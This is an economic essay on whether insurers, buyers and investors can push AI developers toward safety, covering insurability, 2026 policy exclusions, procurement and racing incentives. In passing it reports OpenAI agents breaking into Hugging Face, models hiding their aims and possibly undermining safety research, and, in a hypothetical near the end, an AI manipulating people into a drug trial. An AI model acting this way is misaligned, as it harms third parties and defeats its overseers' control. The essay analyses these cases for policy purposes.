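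The best test of risk-based premiums comes from underground fuel tanks. Trout cites a 2011 study by Yin, Kunreuther and White, which looked at a state that closed its public fund for cleaning up leaks and left tank owners to buy private insurance. The insurers charged more for tanks that were likely to leak, so owners closed or replaced them, and leaks fell by more than 20 per cent. The study compares insurance priced by risk with public cover that wasn't, so it shows that the way premiums are set affects leaks, but not that insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones.

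Other insurers have done much less. Baker and Griffith (2006) found that insurers that cover company directors against lawsuits often do little to prevent misconduct. Talesh (2015) found that insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims mostly coach them on how to avoid being sued. Abraham and Schwarcz add cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking. Trout himself acknowledges that few studies are powerful enough to show whether insurance makes customers, cautious or overconfident, reduce their losses.

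Insurers have done best at reducing risk where they could observe a precaution and knew that it worked. Both conditions hold for old fuel tanks and for drivers with a recording device in the car. Neither holds yet for AI agents, except perhaps for common errors that a test can measure.

### Which tests of insurability AI fails

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Five are actuarial: whether losses occur randomly, how large they could be at most, how large they are on average, how often they happen, and how much more the customer knows than the insurer. The other four are whether premiums are adequate and affordable, whether the limits on cover are acceptable, whether the insurance fits public policy, and whether it is legal.

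CSIS reports that generative AI fails three of the nine criteria for insurability: the largest possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry. This list comes from its detailed discussion. Its opening summary wrongly gives loss frequency in place of the average loss. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), which summarises the Geneva Association's own assessment, confirms the detailed version. In its full report, the Geneva Association rates frequency as a lesser problem and expects it to ease in the medium term, as insurers see more AI losses.

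A shortage of claims would ease over time, but information asymmetry would persist, because a customer can still hide how it uses AI however many claims insurers have paid. The survey behind the report may also point to adverse selection, since the companies most interested in AI insurance were those that used AI heavily or had already suffered a serious failure.

CSIS illustrates the problem of average losses with AI that confidently makes things up, a failure it says has cost companies anywhere from 812 Canadian dollars (Air Canada) to $1.5 billion (Anthropic's settlement). But Anthropic's settlement was over copyright, and another CSIS example, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, involved a deepfake of the firm's executives. An insurer could price these as separate risks, each with a narrower range of losses.

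The Geneva Association also calls its ratings "inherently subjective". A failing grade means only that a risk does not meet the criteria for traditional insurance, and insurers can still cover part of it or change the product.

### The exclusions of 2026

Many insurers have chosen to avoid AI risk. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced an optional clause, effective 1 January 2026, that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. More than 60 insurers filed for their own AI exclusions or adopted standard ones during the year, and CSIS reports that state commissioners approved over 80 per cent of the requests. In July the office confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

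Some AI exclusions are very broad. W.R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, proposed to exclude any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer can't keep its cover under such a clause by using AI carefully, and even giving up AI might not be enough, since someone could still allege that the customer had used it.

The 80 per cent is a share of requests and doesn't show how many companies have lost cover. AIG won the right to exclude generative AI but has no current plans to do so. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that in March 2026 more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still in ordinary policies that don't mention AI. CSIS expects coverage to change as companies renew their policies, with some insurers continuing to cover AI but capping payouts for it at a small fraction of the policy's total limit.

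CSIS illustrates the retreat with a grid of 14 AI risks and eight types of policy. Cover is available for only 13 of the 112 combinations and limited for another nine. Product and general liability policies can cover injuries and damaged property, cyber policies can cover breaches of privacy and security, and employment policies can cover discrimination by hiring software. The grid is a poor measure of what happened in 2026 because the Geneva Association adapted it from work that the broker Aon published in 2023. It also exaggerates the gaps. It includes combinations that nobody would expect insurers to cover even without AI, such as a patent dispute under an employment policy, and customers can buy back some of the excluded cover.

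Exclusions for AI may make companies more careful, because they end a kind of cover that was bad for safety. When an ordinary policy covers AI without mentioning it, the insurer neither charges for the risk nor asks about it, so the policy, like a premium based on revenue, doesn't reward a company for reducing that risk. But a company that doesn't notice the new exclusion won't change its behaviour, and in the Geneva Association's survey from early 2025, more than 60 per cent of medium-sized and large firms believed that their existing insurance covered generative AI.

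### What specialist insurers require

A small market has grown up for companies that want explicit cover.

| Insurer | What it covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Losses when an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard | Its experts evaluate the system and base the price on its error rate |
| Armilla | Errors, invented answers and breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million per customer |
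| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer |
| AXA XL | Tampering with training data, use of data without permission, and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that build or run their own generative models |

Other insurers have added AI to existing products. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters now ask set questions about how a customer governs its AI before they offer cover. This is better than not asking, but cyber insurers did not get beyond asking similar questions.

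Munich Re, which has sold AI performance guarantees since 2018, comes closest to the fuel-tank insurers because it measures the risk and charges accordingly. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that such guarantees can work, but only for narrow systems with a clear measure of success, such as software that screens mortgage applications. An agent with access to a company's email and bank account has no single error rate for an insurer to measure.

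AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1, is the most ambitious attempt to set conditions for agents. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an agent has to reach set scores in tests that an outside firm repeats every quarter. The standard also requires specific safeguards, such as filters that check answers against sources. ISO 42001, the management standard that Microsoft accepts from its suppliers, requires testing but sets no pass mark. This comparison comes from the same paper, which discloses that three of its authors work for AIUC. Quarterly tests are a clear improvement on a yearly questionnaire, but if the length of agents' tasks doubles every four months, it grows by about two-thirds between tests.

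The limits on specialist AI policies may be too low to attract much effort from large insurers. People in the industry told Trout that policies of more than about $100 million get a disproportionate share of an insurer's attention, and the specialist AI policies cover at most half that. But AIUC sells little besides such policies, and Trout finds that niche insurers are particularly good at controlling moral hazard.

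Insurance may also put little pressure on AI developers to make their models safer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model, because one fault could affect thousands of customers at once. An insurer that follows this advice has little reason to charge a deployer less for choosing a safer model. The deployer would still have a reason to choose one, since it would bear the loss. The insurer would also need detailed logs to prove whether the model or the customer's settings had caused the accident.

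### When an exclusion deters and when it doesn't

An exclusion reduces risk if the company stops using AI or uses it more carefully. If the company carries on as before, the exclusion only changes who pays, and a victim may go without compensation. The company's response depends partly on how much it has to lose.

Suppose the payments agent from earlier earns $200,000 a year before any losses. One company that uses it has $20 million and another has $1 million. The second would go bankrupt before fully paying for a $5 million loss. Both care only about their average profit.

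| Insurance | Company with $20 million | Company with $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy covers the agent at no extra charge | Earns $200,000, no check | Earns $200,000, no check |
| Insurer excludes AI | Earns $110,000, with the check | Earns $180,000, no check |
| Specialist policy priced by risk | Earns $95,000, with the check | Earns $95,000, with the check |

When the insurer excludes AI, the richer company starts to check large transfers, because it now bears the whole loss and the check saves it $50,000 a year but costs only $40,000. The poorer company can lose only the $1 million it has, so the check would save it just $10,000. It therefore doesn't check transfers, and its agent is as dangerous as before. A specialist policy would make both companies careful, but the poorer one earns $85,000 more without it and won't buy it unless someone requires it to.

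Neither company gives up the agent in any of these cases. An exclusion is much more likely to stop a company from using AI when a customer or lender demands proof of insurance. According to CSIS, businesses routinely turn away suppliers who can't show they have the right cover. If the agent's owner would lose a client worth $300,000 a year, it will either drop the agent or find a policy that covers it and accept the conditions.

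There is still little evidence about what companies do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which about 60 per cent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors and malfunctions. This shows that many firms are cautious, but not that losing insurance made them so. A client's demand for proof of insurance works only if the client reads the exclusions, because a supplier asked only whether it has liability insurance can truthfully say yes while running an uninsured agent.

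## Whether customers and investors reward safety

A client that asks an AI supplier for proof of insurance can also ask for proof of safety, and buy elsewhere if the supplier provides none. An investor can ask for the same proof and invest elsewhere without it. Premise 4 is that enough clients and investors will do this, even when the safer product costs more, does less or arrives later.

### How a large buyer's terms spread

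The US defence department is the world's largest single customer, with a budget that Tomei and colleagues put at $916 billion a year. Its contractors have long had to protect sensitive defence information on their own computers, but for years the department mostly relied on their assurances that they were doing so. In November 2025 it began to write a stricter three-level scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), into its contracts.

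| Level | Who needs it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies that hold only basic contract information | The company itself |
| 2 | Companies that hold controlled information, such as technical drawings | The company itself or, for more sensitive work, an accredited outside assessor |
| 3 | Companies whose work attracts the most skilled attackers | Government assessors |

Suppose an aircraft maker wins a contract that requires level 2. It sends drawings of a part to a machine shop, which sends them on to a firm that coats the metal. The aircraft maker has to make sure the machine shop meets level 2 before sharing the drawings, and the machine shop has to do the same with the coating firm. The coating firm has to secure its network or lose the work, even if the department has never heard of it.

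Large buyers of AI could pass on safety requirements in the same way, but some of their suppliers would be harder to pressure. A machine shop is too small to refuse an aircraft maker's terms, whereas the developer at the far end of an AI supply chain may be worth more than $1 trillion and can easily refuse a software start-up. Buyers can therefore probably impose terms on small deployers much more easily than on developers, unless the buyer is a government or another giant company.

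CMMC also protects only the buyer's own secrets, so a certified contractor can still build an unsafe aircraft. A bank that wrote similar terms for AI would probably start by protecting its own data and limiting its own losses, and would have little reason to pay for tests of whether a model might harm third parties.

Compliance costs burden small suppliers most. Tomei and colleagues cite research in which a 200 per cent rise in these costs turns a start-up's operating margin from 13 per cent into a loss of 7 per cent. These figures imply that compliance costs rise from 10 to 30 per cent of the start-up's revenue.

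Proponents' historical example of procurement is NASA's strict demands on its Apollo contractors, which did help put people on the Moon. But in 1967, three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test of a spacecraft that a contractor had built to NASA's requirements. Apollo 13 shows how a requirement can get lost in the supply chain. In 1965, the spacecraft's builder told the company that made its oxygen tanks to adapt the heating system to 65 volts. The tank maker never changed the thermostat switches, which suited only 28 volts, and neither the builder nor NASA noticed. One of the tanks exploded on the way to the Moon in 1970.

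NASA also had advantages that customers of AI companies lack. It paid its main contractors' costs, so they didn't have to fund the extra testing themselves, and it kept its own engineers in their factories. It was almost the only customer for a Moon rocket, and it badly wanted the astronauts to return safely.

A supplier may find it easier to apply one customer's standards to everything it sells, but it doesn't have to. Tomei and colleagues say that Boeing keeps to comparably strict standards today because of NASA's procurement rules. Yet two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

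### When the buyer wants fewer limits

A powerful buyer can also push a developer to remove safety limits. The defence department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

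Anthropic sued over the designation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it. A divided appeals panel let the designation stand in September, and Anthropic wants the full appeals court to reconsider that decision.

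The pressure can spread through suppliers much as CMMC does. A company that depends on defence work has a reason to avoid Anthropic's model, Claude, even in projects where no rule forbids it. Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts, and that its reputation could suffer regardless of how the case ends.

So far, Anthropic has been able to afford its refusal. Its 2025 contract with the department was worth up to $200 million, about 1.4 per cent of its annualised revenue of $14 billion in February. By the start of June, annualised revenue had reached $47 billion, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that the company had also just overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up.

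Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. That focus is a more likely reason that revenue more than tripled in four months than admiration for the company's stand, although admiration may have led some private customers to buy more. The dispute is better evidence that a developer with many customers can resist one of them. A start-up that relied on the government for half its sales would have found it much harder to say no.

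### What business customers have chosen

Most of the corporate buyers in the Geneva Association's survey said they would pay more for insurance that covered AI. This doesn't show that they would pay more for a safer model, because they may only want compensation after an accident. A better test would be to offer buyers two models that differ only in price and safety, and measure how much extra they pay for the safer one.

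OpenAI's troubles in 2026 provide a rough substitute. Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. If customers cared a great deal about safety, some should have left.

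There is little sign that customers and investors rewarded safety. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI ended the third quarter with annualised revenue of $50 billion, 77 per cent more than a year earlier, and that sales to businesses more than doubled. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said growth had been slow in the first half of the year and picked up after the company launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Copies of that model were among the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

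Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter compared with OpenAI. As the developer best known for its interest in safety, Anthropic should have gained the most from OpenAI's embarrassment. Its revenue still grew by 45 per cent in three months, to $16.8 billion, but that was slow by its own standards. Mowshowitz mostly blames the quality of its models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra impressed them.

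These figures don't rule out a smaller effect. A year's growth includes many months before the incidents, businesses often sign contracts that they can't leave immediately, and OpenAI might have grown faster without the incidents. Anthropic also had incidents, although it disclosed many only in October. Still, customers evidently cared more about what the models could do than about the incidents.

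Customers may also have decided that they could manage the danger themselves. In August, TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) advised businesses to limit what their agents can do alone, contain failures and prepare to recover from mistakes. This advice is sensible for a deployer that wants to keep using the most capable model, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, because no customer was using the agents that broke in.

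Customers also care about price and flexibility. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have adopted Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Record's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) covers a report by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees, who found that American companies choose such models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs consider their use a security risk.

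A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to send confidential data to the developer, which can make the company safer in one respect. But the developer can't monitor or withdraw a downloaded model, and a user may be able to remove its safeguards. Customers who choose open weights for their own protection can therefore increase the risk to everyone else.

### How investors put a price on risk

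Investors examine a company's accounts, legal position, operations, technology and market before they commit money. The aim, according to a description quoted by Tomei and colleagues, is "to make the buyer comfortable enough to go through with the deal". Investors who aren't comfortable can demand a better price or refuse to invest.

Suppose a company is expected to earn $10 billion a year indefinitely. Investors who want a 10 per cent annual return will value it at $100 billion, because $10 billion is 10 per cent of that. If they discover a risk and want 12 per cent, the value drops to about $83 billion. The company then has to sell 12 per cent of itself, rather than 10 per cent, to raise $10 billion. Its existing owners would gain about $17 billion if they could remove the risk and prove that they had.

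PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, scored Anthropic before its listing. It warned that it would lower one score, and that investors would keep demanding extra return, unless Anthropic showed a credible plan to use more than one supplier after 2029. It gave Anthropic's governance 8 points, but thought the score could fall to 5.5 or rise to 8.5 once the company revealed who would control it. Reliance on one supplier and uncertainty about control are both risks to investors' money. Control of the company may also affect safety, but a supplier shortage would threaten Anthropic's profits without making Claude more dangerous.

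Investors could put far more pressure on a developer than most fines do. Tomei and colleagues consider what would happen if AI incidents cut companies' values by 2 per cent. OpenAI, at its November valuation of $1.25 trillion, would lose $25 billion, which is 25,000 times the largest fine for a single violation of California's SB 53.

The usual way to look for such an effect is to compare the change in a company's share price after an incident with the change expected from the wider market's movement. If a company's shares normally move 1.5 times as much as the market, and the market falls by 1 per cent, they should fall by 1.5 per cent. If they fall by 4 per cent instead, the other 2.5 percentage points may be due to the incident. Nobody can do this for OpenAI's incidents in 2026, because its shares don't trade on an exchange. Anthropic's shares began trading only in November.

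Even a clear fall in a company's share price can be hard to interpret. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day after an advertisement for its chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error. Microsoft had launched a rival chatbot in its search engine the day before. Investors may have sold because they thought Google was falling behind, rather than because it had been careless. If so, the fall gave its managers a reason to move faster.

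OpenAI's fundraising is the best available measure of how investors reacted to its incidents. Its valuation rose 47 per cent, from $852 billion in March to $1.25 trillion in November, over a period that included the break-in, the warnings to more than 100 organisations and the pause. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports that the company received $11 billion in early November and that the total had reached $15 billion by 12 November.

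OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but scaled back its plans when AI shares fell sharply, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in 金融界's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026). The incidents may have made some investors more cautious, but the report attributes the smaller target to the fall in share prices. The money arrived only five weeks after the pause ended, which suggests that a developer can stop its most advanced work for eleven days without losing its investors.

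### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, gave investors an unusually full account of what could go wrong. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or influence the training of the next model. The models have also become better at hiding their aims, which may make it harder for Anthropic to measure how safe they are. The company added that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophe.

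Investors nonetheless bought Anthropic's shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price that day, even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

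Investors may still have taken the warnings seriously. Anthropic had been saying similar things for years, so they may have learned little new. The risk of human extinction also gives investors no reason to value Anthropic's shares less than others, because if AI killed everyone, shares in a soft drinks company would be worthless too. The risk of a smaller disaster that ruined only Anthropic should lower its share price, but that effect is hard to detect when the company is growing so fast.

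Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the prospectus. If so, the company apparently expected investors to regard safety as an expense. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus has little about the risks to people other than investors, and wants AI companies to publish a second one for the public. Securities law is unlikely to require that, since it makes companies disclose what matters to investors.

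Large, diversified investors have a better reason to care about harm to others. Suppose a pension fund owns 1 per cent of every listed company. A listed developer could save $1 billion by skipping some tests, but the resulting accidents would cost other listed companies an expected total of $4 billion. The fund would gain $10 million on its shares in the developer and lose $40 million on the rest, so it would want the developer to run the tests. It would still have no financial reason to consider harm to people or organisations that does not also cost listed companies money.

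Such a fund could do little about it at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally chooses most of the directors. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The company also has a legal duty to weigh its public purpose, the responsible development of AI, against its shareholders' financial interests. These arrangements make it harder for investors to demand either less safety or more.

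Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should test whether the people who can pause a release would still do so after the company missed a revenue target. This is a good question for due diligence, although no document can fully answer it. Investors can't yet compare OpenAI's answer, because OpenAI filed its own IPO papers confidentially in June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026) and now plans to list in 2027.

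### BP before and after its oil spill

Tomei and colleagues credit investors with making BP safer after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed 11 workers and spilled about 4.9 million barrels of oil. Their evidence is that the company later put $5 billion a year into moving from oil and gas to renewable energy.

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and investigators criticised the company's safety culture. This gave investors a warning five years before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, but any questions they asked did not prevent it.

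BP's $5 billion target for low-carbon spending by 2030 is also weak evidence that customers and investors reward safety. BP announced it in August 2020, ten years after the Deepwater Horizon spill, mainly in response to climate change, and building wind farms doesn't make an oil rig safer.

In February 2025 BP reversed course, cutting its planned spending on the energy transition by more than $5 billion a year and raising spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year. Its shares had lagged behind its rivals', and Elliott, a hedge fund known for pressing companies to raise returns, had bought a stake. Investors thus helped undo the change that Tomei and colleagues credit them with. The fall in BP's value in 2010 does show that investors can react harshly to an accident when they expect the company to have to pay for it.

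### The $330 billion estimate

Tomei and colleagues also estimate how much money investors could direct towards responsible AI. They add up the assets of hedge funds ($5 trillion), private equity firms ($5 trillion), sovereign wealth funds ($11 trillion) and American pension funds ($12 trillion). One per cent of the total is $330 billion, about 7,000 times the $46 million that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, gave to AI safety in 2023.

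The sum is correct, but it counts some money twice because pension and sovereign wealth funds invest through hedge funds and private equity firms. The larger problem is that an investment, unlike a grant, need not fund safety research. When a fund buys existing shares in a careful developer, the money goes to the previous owner. When it buys new shares, the developer gets the money but can spend it on faster chips instead. Tomei and colleagues concede that the two figures are not comparable.

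A fairer comparison counts only what investors give up. If they accepted a return half a percentage point lower on $330 billion because the companies were safer, that discount would be worth $1.65 billion a year to the companies, still about 36 times Open Philanthropy's spending. But pension funds have a legal duty to their members, and many could accept a lower return only if they thought it came with less risk.

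### Why developers race, and whether a leader can change that

Two competing developers may each have a reason to cut corners on safety, even if both would prefer that neither did. Suppose they share a market, and each would earn $10 billion before paying $2 billion for safety work. A developer that cuts this work saves the $2 billion and releases its model sooner, which takes $3 billion of business from a careful rival. But it also makes an accident more likely. An accident would turn the public against AI in general, so the added risk costs each developer $3 billion on average.

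| Profits in billions of dollars | B keeps up its safety work | B cuts its safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps up its safety work | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 2, B earns 10 |
| A cuts its safety work | A earns 10, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

A can raise its profit by cutting its safety work, from 8 to 10 if B is careful and from 2 to 4 if B also cuts. A therefore cuts regardless of what it expects B to do, and B does the same for the same reason. Both earn 4, when they could have earned 8 by being careful. Promising each other to be careful doesn't solve the problem, because each would still gain 2 by secretly breaking the promise, and competition law may forbid the agreement.

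Anthropic's prospectus is consistent with this. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company says it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. It is willing to accept outside evaluators inside the company even if its rivals don't, but it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

Proponents reply that customers and investors can change the payoffs. Tomei and colleagues expect a safer developer to attract more capital and win more contracts, until its rivals see the benefits and copy it. Suppose customers noticed that A had cut its safety work while B had not, and moved $3 billion of business from A to B. A would then earn $7 billion instead of $10 billion, and B would earn $5 billion instead of $2 billion. A would now earn less by cutting whatever B did. If B was careful, A would earn $7 billion by cutting and $8 billion by staying careful. If B had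 cut, A would earn $4 billion by cutting and $5 billion by staying careful. Any shift above $2 billion, only a tenth of the two developers' combined sales, would be enough.

The threat of losing customers would be enough to keep both developers from cutting back on safety, if both believed it. But customers would have to be able to see which developer was cutting back, and OpenAI's sales in 2026 give developers little reason to fear that customers would leave.

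Developers copy one another's safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a plan that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar one three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But following a published plan is easy until it requires a company to give something up. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its plan so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company would want that option because, as the table shows, A earns only 2 if B cuts and A doesn't.

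To limit misuse, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. By early December, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the model ranked first among open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

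So a developer can give up some dangerous capability and still compete. But Moonshot's sacrifice was modest, and most of its customers probably wouldn't notice it. Other customers will pay for the skill Moonshot reduced. In November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, and Deutscher reports that its engineers used it to develop 948 ways to exploit flaws in Linux and to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Security teams want a model like this so they can repair such flaws before attackers find them, and a developer that refused to build one would leave those sales to OpenAI.

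## Losses too large or too widespread for a market to carry

Lawsuits and insurance make firms careful only if somebody can pay for the harm. Premise 5 is that firms and insurers can pay for the losses. It fails if a single loss is too large or if one cause produces thousands of losses at once.

### When a firm cannot pay

If a developer has $2 billion in assets and its model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, the average cost to society is $100 million. A $50 million precaution that removed the risk would be well worth taking. But the developer can lose only the $2 billion it owns, so the risk costs it $20 million on average, and it refuses the precaution. Lawyers call a firm *judgment-proof* when it can't pay the full damages a court would award. The part it can't pay doesn't deter it, so this developer would make the same choice if the possible harm were $10 trillion.

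In 1990 the economist Randolph Beard noticed a small effect in the other direction. If an accident bankrupts a firm, the victims take whatever it has left, so money it spent on precautions comes partly out of their share. Because this happens only if there is an accident, at a risk of 1 per cent the victims bear, on average, at most about one cent of each dollar spent on precautions.

Trout cites strong evidence from environmental accidents that firms take less care when they couldn't pay for the damage. He also cites Judson Boomhower's research on oil and gas drilling, which suggests that compulsory insurance can help.

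In 2025, Trout tested whether AI developers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they might owe, by asking whether they could survive a sudden bill for $20 billion. He thinks this is roughly the most any company can insure. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive it. Many start-ups would go bankrupt, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to ask investors for more money. Both have since grown much larger, and Anthropic raised four times that sum in November 2026 alone. Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay was not the main problem with the largest developers. He doubts that their chief executives would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash, and thinks that racing and overconfidence matter more.

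But Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover that much, not because it is the most damage AI could do. He cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. That is more than ten times what Anthropic was worth when it listed, and a developer whose model had helped to start a pandemic would be worth much less by the time the victims sued. US property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital. Every developer would therefore be judgment-proof for a disaster on that scale, and insurers couldn't cover the losses either.

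Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that no one could sue over human extinction, and that a lesser catastrophe might stop the courts from working. An insurer would never have to pay a claim for extinction, so it has no financial reason to charge for the risk or to reduce it.

Trout (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort for risks that private insurers can't cover. He has since explained that the premium for extinction risk would really be a tax on creating that risk, and that the money could pay for safety work. The government would still have to estimate the risk to set the tax. Trout suggests that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might eventually help, but they seem especially unsuited to estimating the risk of extinction, since nobody who bet on it could collect.

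### When many policyholders lose at once

Insurers can normally rely on most customers not having an accident in any given year. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million through an error by their AI agent. If the errors are unrelated, about ten companies will claim each year, and the total will very rarely exceed $20 million. But if all 1,000 use the same model, and the only danger is a fault that would hit them all, insurers will on average face no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion of claims in the other.

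The table assumes that the insurer keeps enough money to pay claims in a bad year and that its investors want a 10 per cent return on the money they contribute. It leaves out the insurer's running costs.

| | Unrelated errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in a bad year | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Premium per company | $10,900 | $100,000 |

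Cover costs about nine times as much when the companies share a model, even though the average loss is the same. Few companies would pay $100,000 to insure against an average loss of $10,000. Trout expects insurers to charge more than 10 per cent of the policy limit for catastrophic AI risks, if they cover them at all, compared with between 0.05 and 0.5 per cent for typical cyber insurance.

Selling more policies helps an insurer when customers' losses are unrelated, because good and bad luck cancel out. But if 10,000 customers all relied on one model, a bad year would cost the insurer $10 billion. According to CSIS, Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

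Real cases fall between these extremes. A fault may harm only the companies that use a model in a particular way, and an insurer can spread its policies over several developers' models. But only a few developers make the leading models, so it can't spread them very far.

CSIS argues that cyberattacks are easier to insure because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others that run the same software. Yet it also mentions the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when one faulty update to a security program crashed computers around the world. The outage cost tens of billions of dollars. Insurers paid between $400 million and $1.5 billion of that, and early reports found no large rise in premiums. Trout sees this as a sign that insurers had priced the risk well. Low policy limits and exclusions also protected them, so their customers bore most of the loss.

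Insurers have coped best with widespread losses they had thought about beforehand. Life insurers plan for pandemics and got through Covid-19 fairly well. Business interruption insurers lost heavily, because they had not foreseen long lockdowns and because courts ruled that some policies covered pandemics after all. Many insurers now cover AI agents under ordinary policies that don't mention AI, which puts them in much the same position as the business interruption insurers.

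### How developers insure themselves

CSIS cites an October 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in insurance cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic has agreed to pay five times as much, $1.5 billion, to settle a single copyright case, and is paying from its own funds. Kalinich has said the insurance industry does not yet have enough capacity for companies like these.

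Losses of this size wouldn't endanger either company. At its current rate of sales, OpenAI takes in $300 million in little more than two days. The low ceiling matters because it means no outside insurer stands to lose much if OpenAI is careless. An insurer that could lose only a small part of $300 million probably won't send its own engineers to inspect the company, though one that could lose $10 billion would.

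Both developers have reportedly considered setting up a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some risks. A captive can save on tax and fees, and it can buy some insurance from outside insurers. The parent still bears any losses that outside insurance doesn't cover, so a captive doesn't make the parent less careful. It doesn't make the parent more careful either, because the parent controls the captive and can overrule any condition it sets.

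### Punitive damages for near misses

Because nobody could pay for the largest harms, Weil proposes charging developers earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the danger. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The developer was lucky that its deceptive system didn't do far more damage. Weil would therefore make the developer pay for the victims' losses plus *punitive damages*, an extra sum based on the catastrophe that might have happened.

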